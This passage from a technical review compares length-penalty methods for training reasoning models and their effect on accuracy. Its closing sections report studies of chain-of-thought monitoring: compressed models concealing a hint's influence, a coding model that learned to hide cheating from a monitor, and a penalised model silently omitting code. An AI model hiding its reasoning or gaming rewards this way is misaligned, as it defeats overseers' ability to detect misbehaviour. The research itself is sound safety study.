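where $a$ is the share of correct responses and $G$ is the group size. Suppose that $\mu=3{,}000$, $s=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.0001$ and $G=16$. The rewards are then:

| Response | RLOO-LP | ALP, half of responses correct | ALP, one in 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.708 | 0.800 | 0.975 |
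| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −0.100 | −0.013 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0 | −0.200 | −0.025 |

With RLOO-LP, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one if $\alpha$ is below 1. ALP doesn't guarantee this. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, a correct response of 16,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.5, while a wrong one of 500 tokens gets about −0.05. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that applying the length penalty only to correct answers can make training more stable, although the reason was still an open question.

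Both penalties can also favour a less accurate method. In the example, RLOO-LP gives a reward of 0.708 to a method that always succeeds in 4,000 tokens. A method that takes 2,000 tokens gets a higher average reward if it succeeds more than 79% of the time.

Changing the penalty's strength can have no effect when every response to a problem is correct. Such a group gives ordinary GRPO no training signal, but a length penalty makes the rewards differ, and GRPO then divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.892 and 0.708 become advantages of +1 and −1, and so would the rewards of 0.989 and 0.971 produced with $\alpha=0.04$. RLOO-LP avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation, while Li and colleagues drop groups in which every response earns the maximum reward.

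### What a harsh penalty does to accuracy

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, measured the effect of a penalty's strength directly. Their method records the shortest correct solution found so far for each problem. A correct response earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record, and a smaller reward otherwise. A wrong response earns 0. They varied the smaller reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

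| Reward for a long correct response | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy | MATH500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12,019 | 27.9% | 81.0% |
| 0 | 1,510 | 7.9% | 43.6% |
| 0.3 | 2,781 | 16.9% | 70.4% |
| 0.5 | 5,350 | 28.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.7 | 7,557 | 35.8% | 84.8% |

When long correct answers earned a reward of 0, no more than wrong ones, the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers. Bian and colleagues chose a reward of 0.5 as their default and report that accuracy and brevity improve together. Both did improve over the untrained model, but the milder penalty scored seven points higher than the default on AIME 2024.

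They motivate the method with a training run in which, over 55 steps, the average response shortened only from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct solution found so far for each problem fell, on average, from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. They conclude that the model could solve the problems far more concisely than it usually did. But the shortest length found so far can never rise as the model makes more attempts, and it will tend to fall, so some of that gap would appear even if the model never changed.

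Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the loss of accuracy comes from poor optimisation rather than from crude penalties. With better-tuned training and truncation as the only penalty, they cut output by over 70% and were more accurate than earlier methods. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model used 3,272 tokens on AIME 2024, about a quarter of the starting model's 13,213. It scored slightly higher than the starting model on MATH500 (93.2% against 92.1%) but lower on AIME 2024 (49.5% against 52.4%) and AIME 2025 (35.6% against 39.4%). Better optimisation may reduce the accuracy lost to shorter reasoning, but some loss remained on the hardest problems.

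### Favouring short responses without changing the reward

A penalty in the reward can give a long correct response a negative advantage, so that training suppresses a right answer. DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) avoids this by leaving the reward alone and weighting the correct responses:

$$\omega(y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1-|y|/C}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the maximum length, and a smaller $\lambda$ favours short responses more strongly. The weights are then scaled to sum to one over the correct responses. With $C=16{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.1$, correct responses of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens get weights of 78% and 22%. With $\lambda=1$, they get 53% and 47%. Training reinforces both responses in either case.

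GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization) samples a large group of responses, keeps only the shortest few and sets the advantages of the others to zero, so the model doesn't learn from them. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) used it to train Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. They report in *Sample More to Think Less* that GFPO removed between 46% and 71% of the length that GRPO added, with no significant loss of accuracy. On AIME 2025, GRPO lengthened responses from 10,900 tokens to 14,800, so removing 46% of the increase saves about 1,800 tokens, or 12% of the whole response. Keeping six responses out of eight removed only 1.8% of the increase.

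Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the shortening. They trained two models on the shortest eight of 16 sampled responses per problem, but both models' responses grew longer, and later in training they grew more than without the filter. The average length in the training logs dropped early on only because the software calculated it after discarding the long responses. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the filter also discards long wrong responses, so training never penalises them.

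The filter could lengthen responses. Suppose the eight shortest responses are two wrong ones of 300 tokens each and six correct ones of 2,000, and the eight longest are all wrong and have 10,000 tokens each. Without the filter, wrong responses average 8,060 tokens, so reinforcing the correct ones makes the average response shorter. Once the filter removes the eight longest, the remaining wrong responses are much shorter than the correct ones, so the same update makes the average response longer.

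The two projects also used different rewards. Shrivastava and colleagues' reward already gave lower scores to long correct answers and penalised repetition, and they trained for only 100 steps. Responses under GRPO still grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens during training, so that reward did not prevent growth by itself. But the filter may need such a reward to work. Running GFPO on Phi-4-reasoning with a plain correctness reward would test this.

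### When a learned reward favours length

No program can check whether a chat answer is good, so developers often use a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Such a model may score longer answers higher even when they are no better. Because the reward then depends on length, training lengthens responses, just as it shortens them under a length penalty.

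Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts in this way, with its reasoning mode turned off. Under ordinary GRPO, its answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With GR³, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the score was 92.8, so the improvement didn't require doubling the length. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lengthened AlpacaEval answers from 737 tokens to 1,993, while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The GRPO formula in the paper doesn't divide by response length, so the reward is a more likely cause of the growth than the loss formula.

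GR³ multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the group's average length, $\bar L$:

$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i}{1+\alpha\,|y_i|/\bar L}$$

At their setting of $\alpha=0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, a response half as long keeps 86%, and a response twice as long keeps 60%. A response with zero reward gains nothing by being short, whereas adding a separate length bonus lets a model earn reward through brevity alone. In Li and colleagues' comparison, that kind of bonus reduced the task reward at every strength they tried.

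Multiplying the reward by a length penalty still causes problems when a reward model gives similar scores to every answer. Suppose an answer of 1,500 tokens scores 0.80 and one of 500 tokens scores 0.78. GR³ changes these rewards to about 0.54 and 0.67, so training reinforces the worse answer and suppresses the better one. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR³ to stored groups of responses and found that it reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when rewards were graded, but only 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

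Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus to short responses whose advantage is already positive. They compared the methods at settings that made responses about 30% shorter than training for quality alone. GR³ kept 70% to 76% of the quality gain from that training, and QGLAS kept 98% to 102%. In their two models, training for quality alone lengthened responses, including reasoning tokens, by only about 10%, so a learned reward doesn't always lengthen responses as much as it did in Li and colleagues' runs.

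### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

To isolate the effect of length, Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, varying only the method and strength of length control. All the main runs used a 16,000-token limit, no KL penalty and one update per batch. Runs with the same model and type of task had the same number of steps.

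They trained all three models on mathematics and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500. They trained the R1-Distill model with RLOO-LP, ALP, DRPO and two versions without a length penalty, which used GRPO's and DAPO's averaging rules. They trained the other two models only with ALP and DAPO's rule.

In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version with ALP scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens and the version without a penalty scored 19.5% at over 12,000. The R1-Distill model did best at an intermediate length on all four benchmarks.

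The same pattern appeared when Nohara and colleagues trained the R1-Distill model on programming problems from DeepCoder-Preview, both without a penalty and with ALP at several strengths. On both HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests, accuracy peaked and then declined as responses grew. Such a peak could explain why responses grew in some of the coding runs without a penalty and shrank in others.

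Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the R1-Distill model's results in mathematics. The pattern remained when they gave every run the same computing time, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain why strong penalties did badly. They also doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, which hardly reduced truncation, so the limit doesn't explain why long responses did badly either.

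One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, for which training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version. Another was AIME 2025, where accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that because AIME 2025 is harder, even the longest responses may have been too short for the best accuracy. But the versions of Qwen3-4B-Base with the longest responses scored no worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. Each exam has only 30 problems, and 24.7% was the best result from several settings, so chance may have contributed to the difference between the two exams.

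### Longer reasoning scatters the answers

A model can find the right answer to more problems and still give fewer right answers overall. To measure this, Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and grouped those with the same final answer. For code, they grouped programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of samples outside the mode:

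$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of samples in the mode for problem $q$.

Suppose two versions of a model answer two problems ten times each:

| Version | Problem A | Problem B | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 9 correct | 3 correct, 5 with the same wrong answer | 60% | 50% | 30% |
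| Longer reasoning | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers | 4 correct, 6 different wrong answers | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The longer version's most common answer is right on both problems, but a single response from it is less likely to be right.

The trained models behaved similarly. Mode accuracy generally kept rising with length after sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall, and mode leakage rose among the longest responses. In several cases, leakage was also high among the shortest responses, but there the mode was often wrong. If the mode is right more often while fewer samples are right, the samples must be more spread out, which explains part of this pattern. The measurements show that the longer versions hadn't simply settled on wrong answers, but not why their samples scattered.

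The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. An intermediate length works best when they take a single response. Longer reasoning may help when they sample many responses and take the most common answer, but it uses much more compute. Shortening responses helps only if they are already too long for the model's use. The results also suggest that spontaneous growth in length is not a reliable sign that the extra text is useful, because training without a length penalty often pushed responses past the most accurate length.

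### How shortening affects monitoring

Shorter reasoning may also be harder to monitor, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. Developers have people or other models read a model's chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a test. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons this monitoring may become less effective.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of shortening reasoning on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. GLP rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. All training used mathematics problems.

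Their first measure was faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning helps another model predict the answers to related questions. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is $(79-70)/(100-70)=30\%$. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the score from 38% to 21%.

Most of the loss came from inconsistent answers rather than from missing information. Before training, Olmo3-7B decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely from the glucose level, and said so in its reasoning. After training with L1, it still described glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level, so no explanation could have made them fully predictable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model, not with one trained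 for accuracy alone, so some of the inconsistency may come from training on mathematics rather than from the pressure to be brief.

The second measure was whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell that a cue had changed the answer. When the cue was information about the user's opinions, monitoring worked almost as well after training as before, even though the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning still tended to begin by summarising the user's views.

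Under the heaviest compression, results were worse on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular answer. With L1's smallest target, 512 tokens, the monitoring score fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, for example from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Among Qwen3-8B responses that gave the hinted answer, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the hint in 40%, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint only as confirmation of a medical argument. The size of the drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how many tokens remained.

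In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss in a much larger model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty on correct answers, and another model rated how complete and understandable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 steps, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems. Leaving out steps lowers this rating almost by definition, so the drop is weaker evidence than a test of whether a monitor can detect a particular influence.

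Luc Feron and a co-author report the opposite effect in *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with a penalty of the same form as RLOO-LP, and compared this with the same training without the penalty ($\alpha=0$). They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, the share whose reasoning stated that the model relied on the hint was higher after training with the penalty. About 59% of the increase under the strongest penalty remained after they adjusted for the change in response length.

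Feron and his co-author's result contradicts Arora and Zanette's earlier finding that length penalties make reasoning less faithful, mainly because the two projects measured faithfulness differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", so a response that mentioned the professor counted as faithful even if it described the reasoning as independent. Feron and his co-author required the reasoning to state that the answer depended on the hint. When they counted mentions instead, they reproduced the earlier results for all but one version of the model.

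They also found a shortcut that a model reading the reasoning could not detect. When they asked the penalised Qwen3-4B to move one method out of a Python class and return the full code, it often left out the methods that came after the one it had moved. The penalty covered the answer as well as the reasoning, so copying unchanged code reduced the reward. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one also needed editing, the model's performance recovered completely.

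### Monitoring after shortening without a penalty

None of these projects compares a model that shortened its responses spontaneously with one that a penalty shortened to the same length. ThinkPrune provides the closest evidence because its only pressure on length is truncation, as in many ordinary training runs. It shortened reasoning by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without reducing Lewis-Lim and colleagues' faithfulness score. But GLP, which rewards brevity, shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%. So an explicit penalty doesn't by itself determine how faithfulness changes.

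Training for correct answers alone can make monitoring easier at first. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with GRPO and no length penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on mathematics raised the models' monitoring score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score then fell by 0.04. Training on instructions with checkable requirements gave a larger and more lasting gain. They also report that a higher length limit in training may reduce the gains in monitoring, even when it improves performance. If so, shortening responses with a length limit need not make monitoring harder. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answer or that a reader can check the reasoning.

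Evidence on length itself is also mixed. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor missed fewer hint-driven answers when explanations were longer, and that compressing the reasoning made models more likely to conceal a hint's influence. Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra length did little by itself. They started with a coding model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating when they rewarded longer reasoning, but 37.4% when they rewarded reasoning that was more informative about the final output, at almost the same average length. Rewarding informative reasoning in the compressed GPT-OSS-120B recovered 56% of the lost rating on science questions and kept 80% of the token savings.
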